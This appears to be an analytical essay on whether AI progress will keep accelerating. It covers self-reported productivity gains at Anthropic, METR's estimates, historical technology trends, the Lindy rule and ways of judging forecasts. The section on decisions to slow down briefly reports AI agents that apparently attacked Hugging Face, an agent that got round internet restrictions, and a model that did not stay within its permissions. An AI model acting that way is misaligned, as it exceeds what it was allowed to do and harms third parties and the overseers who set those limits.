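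The parts of the work that AI can't speed up also limit progress. If two necessary steps use equal amounts of compute and AI eliminates the compute needed for one, the total compute falls only by half. Acceleration may also be confined to tasks whose results are easy to check, with much less effect on the rest of the economy.

### Evidence from inside AI companies

Most evidence about AI's effect on research comes from the companies and their employees:

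| Measure | Result | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged daily by a typical Anthropic engineer | 8-fold rise from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Self-reported |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Self-reported, with ratings by Anthropic's own models |
| Productivity of Anthropic staff using its best internal system | About 12-fold | Self-reported in informal polls |
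| Value of technical workers' output | 1.4- to 2-fold | Self-reported in a METR survey |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's test scores | 1.9-fold | METR's analysis of company data |

Anthropic itself says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) derived a formula for estimating how much that rise benefits researchers. In its simplest version, a researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^β, where β is the share of their work that is coding. If coding were half the job, output would rise 2.8-fold, and if it were a quarter, 1.7-fold.

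People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. In the survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but a much smaller gain in the value of their work. Infobae reports that METR considered the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's polls very weak evidence.

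In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just under twofold, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. METR's best estimate in November was about twofold, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI.

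*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test scores are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' systems. If the 9% estimate from Cunningham and colleagues is right, the formula above implies that algorithms would eventually improve 2.4 times as fast. If compute kept growing at the same rate, ECI scores would then rise about 1.6 times as fast, well within METR's range. METR's findings are therefore consistent with feedback below the threshold, but also with feedback above it.

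The acceleration surprised many specialists. In August 2025, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) gave an 8% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and experts gave a 20% chance. According to thezvi, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR's central estimate is right, these forecasters underestimated AI's effect on research.

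Benjamin Todd has extended Anthropic's automation index into the future and calculates that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. But the index can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off, and the remaining work may be harder to automate. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as writing that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. McCandlish promised a report with the company's own analysis.

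Ramez Naam was more sceptical in September 2026, when he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI later reported that success on the shorter tasks had doubled by October, which weakens his reading, though both sets of figures are self-reported. Compute prices are a check that doesn't rely on company reports. Todd argues that prices should rise if better algorithms are making each chip more valuable, and in May he thought they might be doing so. But growing demand from ordinary users would also raise prices.

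### Decisions to slow down

Companies can also choose to slow down. OpenAI paused some of its RL training for two weeks in August 2026, after finding that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier RL tasks for several weeks that summer. In September, after an agent got round restrictions on internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training and tool use by its most capable systems. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in tests, according to the Wall Street Journal.

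Short pauses barely affect a fast trend. If a capability doubles every four months, a two-week pause leaves it about 8% lower than it would have been, and growth then continues at the same rate. A company would have to pause for half of every year to halve the growth rate. Epoch AI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of 2026.

A lasting slowdown would need an agreement or a law, and support for one is divided. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace its development so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. Later that month Trump vowed never to stifle AI, and he and six technology companies signed a legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

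Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for automated research that could trigger stronger precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July systems was low, but thought those systems might already have crossed that threshold. However, a company that slows down alone risks losing customers and investors to its competitors, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public.

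Apollo depended on one government's budget, so one president could end it. AI has many funders in several countries, which makes it harder to stop, but governments and local communities still control permits for the data centres it needs. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled $85 billion worth over three years. The $85 billion is about 12% of what the four largest spenders planned to spend in 2026 alone, so opposition on this scale would slow the growth in compute only slightly.

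## How long exponential growth usually lasts

Periods of fast technological growth vary widely in length. Fast growth lasted about four years in DNA sequencing, twenty in aircraft speed and more than fifty in the number of transistors on a processor. Studies of dozens of technologies suggest that past rates of cost reduction predict future costs fairly well for about a decade, although individual forecasts can be far off and the data leave out most technologies that failed. Under a rule based only on a trend's age, AI's growth since 2019 has a 22% chance of ending within two years, and the faster growth since 2024 has a 44% chance.

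### The cases side by side

| What grew | Fast growth | What drove it | What slowed it | What kept improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human spaceflight | 1957–1972 | Government money, to beat the Soviet Union | Political choice | Robotic probes |
| Launches to orbit | 2020–2025 | Starlink satellites on reused boosters | Fewer Falcon 9 flights as SpaceX turned to Starship | Too early to tell |
| Aircraft speed record | 1945–1965 | Jet engines and military demand | Cost and lost demand | Safety, fares, fuel use |
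| Fall in sequencing cost | 2007–2011 | A switch to new machines | The end of the switch | Cost, but more slowly |
| Processor clock speed | 1970s–2004 | Smaller transistors at lower voltages | Physical limit (leakage and heat) | Transistor counts, energy efficiency |
| Transistors per processor | Since 1971 | Smaller transistors, then larger processors | Little slowdown so far, though density lags | – |
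| Solar installations | 2008–2025 | Cheaper panels and subsidies | Chinese pricing rules, crowded grids | Total capacity |
| AI time horizon | Since 2019 | More computing power and better methods | No clear slowdown by late 2026 | – |

Of these trends, only clock speed directly hit a physical limit. Aircraft could have flown faster and astronauts could have kept going to the Moon, but nobody wanted to pay for either. A forecaster who looked only for physical limits would have expected most of these trends to last longer than they did.

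AI spending has grown quickly, as Apollo's did. NASA's spending doubled every 20 months until 1966, and the four largest AI spenders planned to raise theirs even faster in 2026. Unlike NASA, they earn revenue from what they build and don't depend on one government's budget.

Chip makers also paid for research out of sales, but they only had to double that research every ten years to keep the trend going. The computing power used in the largest AI training runs has grown fivefold a year, so AI companies are approaching the limits on their inputs much faster than chip makers did.

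DNA sequencing may be the closest parallel to AI's 2024 acceleration. AI companies began to rely on reasoning training at about the time progress sped up, and if that one change caused the acceleration, its effect should fade as the easy gains run out. But AI already does part of the research on new AI systems, whereas sequencing machines didn't help design their successors.

Each increase in aircraft speed saved passengers less time than the last. Longer AI tasks, by contrast, may be worth more to customers, because a system that can finish a week's work can replace more supervision than one that can finish an hour's. Solar power and AI both depend on local grids, and forecasters have predicted a plateau too early in both fields. One company accounted for most of the growth in launches to orbit, and the best evidence for a second acceleration in AI also comes from a single company, Anthropic.

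To estimate a base rate, a forecaster needs a larger set of technologies than these eight famous cases, and one not chosen for their dramatic histories.

### Six forecasting rules and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, solar panels and transistors. Each series covered between 10 and 39 years. The team tested six forecasting rules by fitting each one to the data available by a chosen past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened later, a method called hindcasting.

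One rule was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, the learning curve often applied to solar panels, in which cost depends on cumulative production. The others used annual production or combined several causes. A rule that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that the team dropped it from the comparison.

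Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. They performed similarly because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, then costs fall by 20% every three years, and both laws give the same forecast. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, and by a similar amount, so their agreement is only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

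The two laws make different predictions when growth in production changes. If production stops growing, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues couldn't test this properly because production rarely fell much in their data. The solar industry may soon provide a test, since installations were on course to fall in 2026.

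Forecast errors grew steadily with each additional year ahead, with the square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rising by about 0.025 a year. For electricity from household solar panels, the forecast was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules, so knowing how erratic a technology has been is more useful than choosing the best rule.

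### Why errors grow faster than the forecast period

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They modelled cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where y(t) is the natural logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. With a drift of −0.10, cost falls by about 10% in a typical year. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage makes solar panels more expensive one year, the model starts its next forecast from the higher price, whereas someone who had drawn a trend line through the data would expect the price to return to the line.

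To forecast h years ahead, the model takes the latest value and adds h times the average of the last m yearly changes. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- Each future year brings a new shock. After h years, the shocks have a combined variance of K²h.
- The average of m past changes differs from the true drift, with a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies this mistake by h, so it contributes a variance of K²h²/m.

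The total error variance is therefore

K²(h + h²/m)

The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of this variance, in multiples of K.

| Years ahead | From 7 yearly changes | From 30 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 5.8 |

With data on seven yearly changes, the typical forecast error is about three times as large ten years ahead as two years ahead. When a forecast extends further into the future than the data extend into the past, most of the error variance comes from uncertainty about the growth rate. More data can reduce that part of the error, but not the part that comes from future shocks.

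### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only six years of data. Errors grew with the forecast period much as the formula predicted, but squared errors were about twice the predicted size.

Farmer and Lafond's explanation is that shocks tend to persist, with good years following good years and bad years following bad ones. Adding this effect made the formula match the forecast errors closely. However, they chose the strength of the effect to produce that match, and the value they chose was more than twice the average they had estimated from the individual technologies. The match still has some value because a single number had to fit forecasts of 20 different lengths.

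Forecasts of up to 11 years showed no significant tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress. Over longer periods, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but there was much less data. Some technologies did change course abruptly. The measured errors include these breaks, which were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

If the rapid fall in DNA sequencing costs from 2007 to 2011 had continued, sequencing a genome would have cost about a hundredth of a cent in May 2022. It actually cost $540. Because the yearly changes had varied so much, the formula gives a typical error of roughly 300-fold in either direction for this forecast, but the actual cost was still more than two and a half typical errors away on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster using the formula would have known that the estimate was almost worthless, but would still have considered the actual outcome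 unlikely.

Forecasts improved when they used more history, at least up to 16 yearly changes. For AI, this favours forecasting from the whole record since 2019, in which time horizons doubled every seven months, over forecasting from the faster growth since 2024. So far, the longer record has given less accurate forecasts, implying only about a third of the time horizon that Claude Opus 4.6 reached in February 2026.

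In these data, technologies that improved faster were also less predictable, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, measured in logarithms. If this relationship held for AI, a seven-month doubling time would give a K of about 0.9, and a two-year forecast from seven yearly changes would typically be off by a factor of four, or about 15 months of progress. This is only an illustration, because AI's time horizon has grown faster than any of the 53 technologies improved, and it measures ability rather than cost.

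Solar panels suit this forecasting method well. In 2013 they cost 82 cents per watt, and prices had been falling by about 10% a year. If that trend continued, the price would be about 15 cents per watt in 2030, in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly price changes to calculate a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Leaving the persistence of shocks out of the formula lowers that chance to about 1%.

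They were more cautious about forecasting production, which seemed more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth. Extending solar energy's past growth suggested it could provide 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and a much smaller share of all energy. Forecasts of AI spending or the number of chips sold are more like this forecast than like forecasts of cost.

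### Technologies missing from the data

Failed technologies seldom leave long data series. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, measured in the same unit. Concorde's builders stopped after a few aircraft, and NASA never produced the nuclear engine it had been developing for Mars. Such a database can show how steadily established technologies improve, but not how often promising ones become established.

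Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies makes trends look even more persistent. They wanted to study improving technologies, so they excluded 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. But they judged improvement over the whole record, including the years they later used to test forecasts. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to exclude nuclear power. American forecasts of its cost were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

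The remaining 53 technologies are also not very varied, since 39 of them are chemicals or metals. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so it ends just before the 1973 oil crisis, which sharply raised the cost of making many chemicals. Only five of the technologies became cheaper by more than about 12% a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Those five are the most similar to AI, so a forecaster who wants a reference class of very fast trends has far fewer than 53 cases.

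Farmer and Lafond repeatedly removed half of the technologies at random and got similar results, so no small group of technologies was responsible for their findings. This test can't account for technologies that never entered the database, and their absence may make progress look more predictable than it is. Poor data may make it look less predictable, and Farmer and Lafond expect that cleaner data would correct this. For example, the database recorded only the price of televisions, although their quality improved greatly, and some series mix prices with costs.

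### The Lindy rule

In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposed using the Lindy rule as a simpler approach for forecasters who know nothing about a trend's causes. Under this rule, a trend's median remaining life equals its age so far.

He illustrates it with two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A passer-by who knows nothing else about geysers should expect the second to erupt much sooner, because arriving in the last hour of a 100,000-year wait would be an extraordinary coincidence.

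The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose an observer comes across a trend at a random point in its life. If its age is a and its total life is T, then the fraction a/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least another y years if T is at least a + y, which means that a/T is no greater than a/(a + y). The probability of that is a/(a + y), so the probability that the trend ends within y years is

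y / (a + y)

Alexander dates AI's rapid progress from 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, and the chance that it lasts at least another seven is 50%.

This distribution, a form of the Pareto distribution, has a finite median but an infinite mean, because very long lifetimes are unlikely but long enough to make the average infinite. The middle 90% of outcomes for a seven-year-old trend runs from about four months to 133 years. Alexander also states the rule in terms of how long a trend lasts "on average", which would give a different answer. A Pareto distribution with a mean remaining lifetime of seven years would fall off more steeply, and the chance of the trend ending within two years would be 40%.

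The result also depends on when the trend began:

| Trend in AI | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Progress since the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012 | 14 years | 12.5% |
| Progress since 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth since spring 2024 | 2.5 years | 44% |
| Anthropic's further speed-up since October 2025 | About 1 year | 67% |

These figures can all be right, because AI could return to its earlier growth rate and still keep improving. The rule supports continued growth more strongly than continued acceleration. This would be true in any field, because an acceleration always starts after the growth it is part of, and so has lasted for less time.

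Whether a trend lasts can depend heavily on how it is defined, as Moore's law shows. By 1975, the number of components on a chip had been growing exponentially for 16 years, doubling every year. Under the rule, the exponential growth and the yearly doubling each had a 25% chance of lasting until 2024. The exponential growth did last, but it soon slowed to a doubling every two years.

The rule allows for such a wide range of outcomes that they rarely contradict it. When Apollo 11 landed, the trend that had begun with Sputnik was nearly 12 years old, and the rule gave a 22% chance that it would end by the last Moon landing in 1972. It gave a 20% chance that the rapid fall in sequencing costs would end within a year of October 2011. Neither ending was especially surprising at those odds, but a forecaster using the rule would not have expected either.

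The assumption that we observe a trend at a random point in its life is also doubtful, because people often ask how long a trend will last after it has recently become spectacular, which may happen late in its life. The rule also fails for anything that wears out, since a healthy 80-year-old does not have an even chance of reaching 160. The growth in AI spending has something like a maximum age, because at 77% a year, spending would exceed the current output of the United States by 2033. Alexander recommends the rule for people who lack this kind of information, so it doesn't suit anyone who knows about that limit.

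He uses it mainly to challenge people who say that AI will never reach some alarming level. He thinks they should either offer a model of what will stop AI progress or explain why they don't accept the Lindy rule as a default. That is a reasonable demand, but it applies equally to anyone who claims that progress will keep accelerating. His examples of plateaus predicted too early, including the sigmoid fitted to METR's data, show that people make this mistake but not how often, because he chose predictions that were wrong.

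### Objections to trusting the curve

A debate on the Effective Altruism Forum had raised many of the same points nine months earlier. It began in *Lizka's Quick takes* (2021), a running thread by Lizka, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI. In August 2025 she wrote that sceptics are often right that the cause of a trend will run out, but wrong that the trend will end, because something unexpected takes over. She concluded that the long curve is then a series of S-curves. *The real cost of sequencing* also describes the history of computer chips as overlapping S-curves from different innovations.

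Lizka accepted that some trends have firm limits, giving the example of a baby, who won't keep growing fast enough to weigh trillions of pounds by age ten. But Lizka claimed that people who study the particular causes of a trend tend to underestimate what could replace those causes, because existing obstacles are easier to see than ways around them.

titotal, a critic of the AI 2027 timelines, asked why each new development should arrive just in time to keep growth exponential. A series of S-curves can have long flat stretches, and titotal cited the "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed, as examples lasting decades. Ben West, a co-author of METR's original time-horizon study, questioned whether the winters had interrupted progress at all. They are usually dated from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000, and neither is visible on a chart of computer chess performance. However, chess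 programs also benefited from faster chips throughout, so their progress may reflect only better hardware.

Eli Rose doubted that we should generally assume exponential growth will continue, and gave world population as a case where there are good reasons to expect it to slow. West replied that people who predict an end to exponential population growth have a notoriously bad record. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, answered that population growth had already been slowing for 60 years. The data support Rose and Lewis on this point, since the world has added about a billion people every 12 years over that period, which is closer to linear growth than exponential.

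Lewis then made the most careful case against extending trends. A population of 1,000 growing by 0.9% a year would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe after about 20,000 years, so all exponential growth must eventually slow. Forecasters can't tell when from early data, so their forecasts depend heavily on what they believed beforehand. Lewis guessed that they should start by weakly favouring an early inflection point, but warned that "exceptions and big misses abound". He thought that knowing the causes of growth usually matters much more than this starting assumption, but he wasn't sure that anyone understood AI well enough to forecast from its causes.

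Lizka replied that she wanted forecasters to give some weight to the curve continuing, as a counterbalance to stories about bottlenecks, and said this approach had performed well. She wasn't claiming that trends stay exactly exponential. Rose asked which kinds of trends it had worked for, and how well. For instance, someone who extrapolated Spain's economic growth in 2009 would have been badly wrong about the next ten years.

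Farmer and Lafond had already tested this for the costs of technologies that succeeded. Forecasts that extended the past rate showed no clear bias for about 11 years, which supports Lizka. After that, progress fell slightly short of the forecasts, as Lewis's assumption would predict. No comparable test exists for trends in AI capabilities, or for technologies that looked promising early on and then failed.

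## How to judge a forecast of continued acceleration

Researchers who checked old technology forecasts found that extending a trend was usually more accurate than asking experts for a date, and that forecasts about computers were more accurate than most. Both findings support extending AI's trend for a year or two. But the measured accuracy depends heavily on what counts as a correct forecast, and AI forecasters have recently been both too cautious and too bold. A forecaster can allow for this by assigning probabilities to several growth rates instead of defending one.

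### How accurate old technology forecasts were

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 300 forecasts in a project for the US Department of Defense. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored predictions that five sources made in the 1990s about the year 2020. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how a panel judged 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener expected in 1967 to arrive by 2000.

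| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 300 on technology | 1–10 | Event happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| From the same set | 11 or more | Event happened close to the predicted year | 14% |
| 81 on military technology | 20–30 | Technology available anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| 100 on technology | Up to 33 | Panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |

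The gap between 14% and 76% comes partly from the scoring. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the forecast period in either direction, so a forecast made in 1995 for 2020 had to come true between mid-2012 and mid-2027. If the forecast was for a weapon that appeared in 2005, it would have been a miss under that rule but a success for Kott and Perconti, who only asked whether the weapon was available by 2020. Kott and Perconti also left out vague predictions and those about naval, air and nuclear weapons. Their ten raters were senior US Army scientists, who gave 637 ratings. Depending on how Kott and Perconti summarised the ratings, the same 81 forecasts were 76%, 81% or 89% accurate. None of these figures reflect important technologies that the forecasters failed to predict.

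Only two of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues examined, the forecast's method and its time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. Events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later. A larger follow-up of 1,055 forecasts also found numerical trends more accurate than opinion, according to New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Six of the eight forecasting methods in the follow-up beat a random guess.

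Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, tested whether the pattern held for forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects that also included population, energy and the economy. She analysed 423 forecasts, with RAND's 1964 study among the sources. Trend analysis again beat expert opinion, but forecasts of more than 20 years were no less accurate than forecasts of ten. However, she also used the 30% rule, which allowed a ten-year forecast to be wrong by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Equal accuracy under this rule means that errors in years grew roughly in proportion to the forecast period.

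In all the studies of technology, forecasts about computing were more accurate than forecasts about other fields. About 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about half in other fields. Albright suggested that steady trends in capability and cost were already visible in 1967. Kott and Perconti found a similar split, with 87% accuracy for technologies that gather or process information and 65% for those that act physically. This is some reason to trust trends in AI more than trends in fields such as aircraft. But some forecasters who relied on exponential progress were very inaccurate. Dan Luu, who scored the predictions of well-known futurists, gave the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3%.

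In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser doubts that anyone can learn much from such studies. He worked for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that commissioned Mullins's report. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and many had little incentive to be accurate. There is also usually no simple rival forecast, and without one a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. He did not find the random guesses in these studies a convincing substitute.

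Neither Fye and colleagues nor Mullins recorded whether a forecaster expected growth to continue at the same rate or to speed up. Their results support extending measured trends, but they don't show how often forecasts of continued acceleration come true.

### AI forecasts have missed in both directions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, has found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, or standard tests. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said recent results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

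For 2025 alone, forecasters as a group erred the other way and predicted too much progress, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which concludes that they shouldn't change their views much as a result. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than people who expected it later. But someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still doubt that they measure progress toward human-level AI.

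AI 2027, the scenario built partly on Lifland and Jurkovic's timelines, also predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If that ratio held, a milestone set two years into the scenario would take about three years.

The individual grades vary widely around the average. Revenue at the leading AI companies was ahead of the scenario, according to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the graders. AI's effect on programmers' productivity was well behind, partly because the scenario started from too high an estimate. The AI Futures Project explained in a discussion of the grades that when the scenario was written, METR had not yet published its experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Correcting the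 starting estimate lowers the grade even if productivity then rose as fast as predicted.

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, forecast that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's otherwise admiring *Introducing AI 2027* notes that both happened in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he expected did not arrive. A forecaster can therefore be too cautious about some parts of a field and too bold about others, and a correction that improves one forecast may make the next one worse.

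### Choosing a reference class

A base rate is only as good as the choice of reference class. Apollo suggests that rapid progress can stop soon after its greatest success, while Moore's law suggests that it can outlast many predictions of its end. Earlier periods of AI optimism mostly ended in disappointment. In 1965, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Today's AI resembles all of these cases in some respects, so people can pick whichever one supports the conclusion they already want. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls disputes over which cases to use "reference class tennis".

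One way to limit this is to choose the cases before looking at what they imply. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes a procedure by the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong. An administrator defines the question with help from unbiased experts, or from experts with opposing biases. At least five experts then list every similar case they can think of, rate each one's similarity, and match its outcome to a possible answer. A rule fixed in advance turns these ratings into a forecast, for example by copying the outcome of the most similar case. A forecaster can also keep several classes of cases and use the ratings to weight them.

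Suppose the question is whether growth in AI's time horizon will stop within two years. The percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic. Real percentages would require a list of cases in each class, including those that failed with little notice.

| Reference class | Weight | Chance of stopping within two years | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government crash programmes, such as Apollo | 20% | 40% | 8% |
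| Long computing trends, such as Moore's law | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Earlier periods of AI optimism | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Total | 100% | – | 25% |

Picking one class would give either 10% or 40%. A weighted average of all three varies less, even when the weights change a lot. Raising the weight on computing to 80% and splitting the rest equally lowers the answer to 16%, and cutting it to 20% raises the answer to 34%. The average is still no better than the base rates that go into it, and it won't correct them if every class leaves out the same kind of failure.

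Epoch AI prefers to start from the engineering and work out what a particular technology would require. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used the physics of rockets to show that liquid fuel could carry a vehicle into space, 41 years before a rocket got there. Epoch AI admits that it chose examples where this approach had worked. The approach is also better at showing what is possible than at predicting when it will happen. Engineers in 1969 had a plausible design for a Mars mission, but nobody funded it.

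### A procedure for judging the forecast

Someone who wants to judge a claim of continued acceleration can work through six steps:

1. Name the measure, and say how it relates to the outcome people care about.
2. Say whether the claim is that absolute gains will grow, that the growth rate will stay constant, or that the growth rate will rise.
3. List the causes of past growth and what could limit or replace each one during the forecast period.
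4. Take a base rate from several reference classes, with weights chosen beforehand.
5. Give probabilities to continuation, slowdown and speed-up that add up to 100%.
6. Write down what evidence would change those probabilities, and when it should be available.

The choice of measure can decide whether there is a trend at all. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2021), in *Anticipating the Next Technology*, studied infantry weapons from medieval bows to assault rifles. The energy of the projectile followed no regular trend over 800 years. The team then combined its speed and mass with the weapon's range and rate of fire in the formula

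f = k · V^a · D^b · R^c · M^d

where V is the projectile's speed, D the effective range, R the rate of fire, M the projectile's mass and k a scaling constant. They set a at 2 and estimated the other exponents by looking for values that made f follow a smooth curve over time. The result grew superexponentially. But because the team built the measure to be regular, its smoothness is weak evidence that weapons really improved so steadily. Five descriptions of the growth, including an ordinary exponential and a single increase in the growth rate in 1832, fitted about equally well.

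A forecast also has to be precise enough to be proven wrong. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wishes it had been more precise and had included earlier milestones. Using its own definition, Redwood Research put the probability at around 6%. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, warns that people make badly wrong predictions when they jump between the time scales of research and deployment. A forecast that AI will complete a week-long test task by some date is therefore different from a forecast that companies will rely on it for week-long projects by then.

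Listing the causes of past acceleration is a way to test the assumption that it will continue. As a further safeguard, the National Research Council recommends combining at least two kinds of forecast, such as a trend extrapolation and expert judgment.

The last step makes it harder to explain away a failed forecast. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the series' main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to grade. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict, so readers can check later whether the grading standard has changed.

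### A worked example

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the longest horizon of any system two years later, and starts with three possible paths:

| Path | Calculation | Horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every four months | 12 × 2⁶ | 768 hours |
| Doubles every seven months | 12 × 2^(24/7) | About 129 hours |
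| Doubles every four months for a year, then stops | 12 × 2³ | 96 hours |

After two years, AI on the fastest path reaches tasks that take a person about 19 weeks, at 40 hours a week. On the other two paths, it reaches tasks that take two or three weeks. A year of fast growth followed by a complete halt leaves AI only slightly behind two years of steady growth at the slower rate.

Suppose the forecaster gives the paths probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The 25% for a halt matches the invented reference-class example, and the other two are also illustrative. There is then a 25% chance of 96 hours and a 60% chance of 129 hours or less, so the median is 129 hours. If the fastest path had a probability of 51%, the median would jump to 768 hours. The jump is this large only because the forecast allows just three outcomes.

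A more realistic forecast includes variation around each path. The next table assumes that this variation follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one doubling, so the horizon has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of two of its path. The table also adds a superexponential path, in which the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. That path reaches about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work.

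| Every four months | Every seven months | Halt after a year | Speed-up | 10% chance of less than | Median | 10% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 35% | 0% | 50 hours | 140 hours | 790 hours |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 0% | 60 hours | 210 hours | 1,200 hours |
| 60% | 25% | 15% | 0% | 70 hours | 420 hours | 1,500 hours |
| 30% | 35% | 25% | 10% | 60 hours | 220 hours | 2,400 hours |

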